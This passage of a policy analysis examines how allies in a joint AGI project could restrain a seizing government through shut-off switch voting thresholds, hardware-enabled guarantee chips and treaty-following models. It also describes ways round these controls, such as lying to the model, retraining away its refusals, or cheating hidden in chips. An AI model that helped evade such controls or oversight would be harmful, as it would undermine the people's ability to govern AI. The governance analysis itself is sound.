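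Retraining could take longer than the table suggests. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and one country would find runs of that size harder to repeat. Foreign engineers might also leave, and some Americans might refuse to help. Even so, the delay seems likely to last months rather than years.

A few months could matter a great deal if six allies still had a working copy, because they would have AGI while the United States did not. A president would therefore give up an advantage by leaving, which is the best argument for the plain six-of-nine rule. But the rule would also give the United States a strong reason to take the weights before announcing its departure, or to sabotage the allied data centres afterwards.

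The allies could strengthen their position by hosting more of the computers. If a quarter of the computers were in the United States, the figure in the first row of the table would rise to 400 days. The allies could also insist that the final stages of training happen abroad, so that American machines would hold the finished model only under the founders' conditions.

But spreading the computers very widely would be a mistake. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if chips are spread among many small owners, and recommends keeping them in a few large data centres that officials can track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, also bases its system on gathering chips into monitored facilities. Putting one or two large sites in each of several founding countries would give the allies physical control of some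 of the computers while keeping inspection feasible.

### Who could use a shut-off switch

Forethought would give the leaders of all founding countries access to shut-off switches. It does not specify whether one leader could use them alone, which would greatly change how the switches work.

If any founder could stop the project, a president would have to win over or disable all eight allies before seizing it. But New Zealand could threaten to shut down a $500 billion project unless it got a better trade deal. A hacker who broke into one government's system, or a leader who misread a false alarm, could also stop the project. If six founders had to agree to a shutdown, blackmail and accidents would be much less likely, but a president could keep the machines running by pressuring just three allies.

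The next table compares several thresholds using two invented figures. It assumes that each of the nine founders has a 5% chance each year of wrongly trying to stop the project, and that each of the eight allies has a 70% chance of acting if the United States really seizes it. It also treats the governments' decisions as independent.

| Founders needed to stop the project | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance that the allies stop a real seizure | Allies the US must keep from acting |
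|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99% | 6 |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 81% | 4 |
| 6 | Under 0.001% | 55% | 3 |

Three looks like the best of these numbers. It removes most of the accidents and prevents any single government from blackmailing the others, while barely reducing the allies' ability to respond. Some writers on AI deterrence favour a similar threshold, around 30% of members, so that a majority cannot protect a dangerous project by declining to intervene.

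The real differences would be smaller than the table implies, because governments influence one another. One false intelligence report could alarm three allies at once, and an American threat to withdraw troops could keep several from objecting. Still, the founders would have good reason to make the model easier to stop than to start. They could require six shares to decrypt the weights and three votes to shut the machines down.

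MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. The newsletter version of Forethought's proposal includes a softer alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This largely solves the blackmail problem, since no ally could stop the whole project. But it would restrain a president only if the allies owned a large share of the chips inside the United States. If they owned only the chips on their own territory, destroying them would leave the allies with none and the American half intact.

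A shut-off switch also has to work when the host government doesn't want it to. If it works by sending the machines a command, the host can try to block the command. A safer design makes the machines stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. This design would also be easier for a nervous ally to use, because the ally would only have to withhold permission instead of openly shutting down an American data centre.

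The harm from using any switch would grow over time. If AGI came to run hospitals, banks and power grids in all nine countries, a full shutdown would hurt the allies as well as the United States, so a president might doubt they would do it. The founders could make the threat more believable with partial measures, such as pausing new training or American government use while leaving essential services running.

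### Chips that enforce shared rules

The most developed proposal for giving several governments joint control over the machines is to build the rules into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. It could encrypt weights so that only other approved chips could use them, or prevent a large training run from starting unless several governments approved it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable itself.

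Governments would change the chips' rules by digitally signing software updates. A chip that did not receive an update every three months or so would stop working. The simplest arrangement in Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, requires every approving state to sign a new rule, but lets a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. No single state could then shut down the chips, or threaten to, by refusing to sign an extension.

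With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of all eight allies to loosen the rules and of four to keep the chips working. A president who seized the American machines could still use them under the current rules until the last update expired, which might take three months. If updates expired sooner, that risk would be smaller, but an accidental shutdown would be more likely.

Petrie and colleagues think that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such an agreement overnight. A state that could make chips could leave gradually by producing chips without the guarantee processor, but the others would have time to react. This would be slow for the United States, because no country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself. But the agreement would also have to cover the ordinary AI chips already in private American data centres, or a president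 could use those instead.

Some of the most important rules for restraining a president would be hard to build into a chip. A processor can count computations or check a signature, but it cannot determine what someone will do with the result. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model looks for weaknesses in a computer system, and the chip cannot detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. A rule against using AI to persecute citizens would be even harder to build in. Requiring the allies' signatures for each new deployment is more practical, because the governments would make the judgement and the chip would only check for their approval.

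One member might also find a secret way around the rules, then refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, becoming the only state not bound by the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because the other members could stop complying as soon as they detected cheating.

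That argument depends on the members being rivals of similar strength. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two sides racing for AI, cooperation could last if the first to defect had at most a 75% chance of winning, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, defecting at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, almost the same as the value of cooperating, which is 1. A president far ahead of the allies might put the chance of winning at 95%, which raises the value of defecting to 1.28. The freedom to stop complying would therefore give the allies little protection, and chips that refused to run would give them much more.

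### How ready the technology is

Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware controls by how close they were to working in April 2026. Those most relevant to a joint project received discouraging ratings.

| Control | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Deployable now |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
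| Several governments jointly approving training runs | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats states holding keys to one another's AI infrastructure as the optimistic case, and its recommendations assume that states don't hold such keys.

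A joint project could start with its own data centres without waiting for every chip in the world. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares approaches ranging from software changes to custom chips, with the quicker ones generally less secure. Petrie and colleagues suggest early versions could combine existing security features with locks, seals and cameras. This would make secret cheating riskier but would not stop soldiers ordered to take over the building.

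Ansari argues that controls should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and don't have to be unbreakable. Even a government with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that inspectors test about one in every thousand finished devices. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised chip if 1,000 were compromised, and a more than 99% chance if 5,000 were. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each chip have two guarantee processors, supplied by groups of countries that distrust each other, and work only if the two agree.

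These measures would help against a president who wanted to cheat while staying in the project, but much less against one who seized the machines openly and did not care about leaving evidence.

The debate in Washington is about controlling other countries' chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The American chip industry's trade association called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' locations, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The same technology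 could help the members of a joint project keep track of its computers. But Congress would have to accept foreign controls on American chips, which would be much harder than accepting American controls on foreign ones.

### AI that follows a treaty

The founders could also try to put the restraint into the model. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) proposes AI agents that carry out their users' instructions but first reason about whether an action would break a particular treaty, and refuse if it would.

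This restraint would be built into the weights, so the model would still refuse to help with a forbidden use even if a president seized the data centre and had a complete, decrypted copy. It would also fit Forethought's plan to let the founders vote on limits to the model's behaviour. The designers would have to decide what the model should do after a member left the treaty. The allies would want it to keep following the original text, because a restraint that ended on withdrawal would disappear when they needed it most.

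The method depends on the model reading the treaty correctly and acting on it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies this as a technical gap, because the proposal assumes that an AI can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. Treaties are often deliberately vague, and governments argue for years about what they mean. A president's staff could also lie to the model, for example by saying the allies had consented. Digital signatures from the allies would help with that lie, but not with false claims about who was attacking whom.

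Training might also fail to produce an AI that would obey the treaty in a real crisis. A model could pass every test involving hypothetical violations and still help with a real one that looked different.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases much like a test improved its scores on that test but not on separate audits. The benefits carried over to quite different situations when they trained it on ethical dilemmas that people faced, or on documents explaining how the model should act and why. Developers of a model meant to follow a treaty should therefore probably teach it the reasons for the rules as well as examples of violations. Those results came from older models, and nobody has shown that such training would work for a treaty when a head of state is giving the orders.

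A hostile government that had the weights might be able to undo even successful training. Further training can change a model's behaviour, and Ansari notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original run. Treaty-following AI would therefore work best on machines that blocked retraining without the founders' approval. If a president fully controlled the machines, it might delay misuse only until willing engineers had altered the model.
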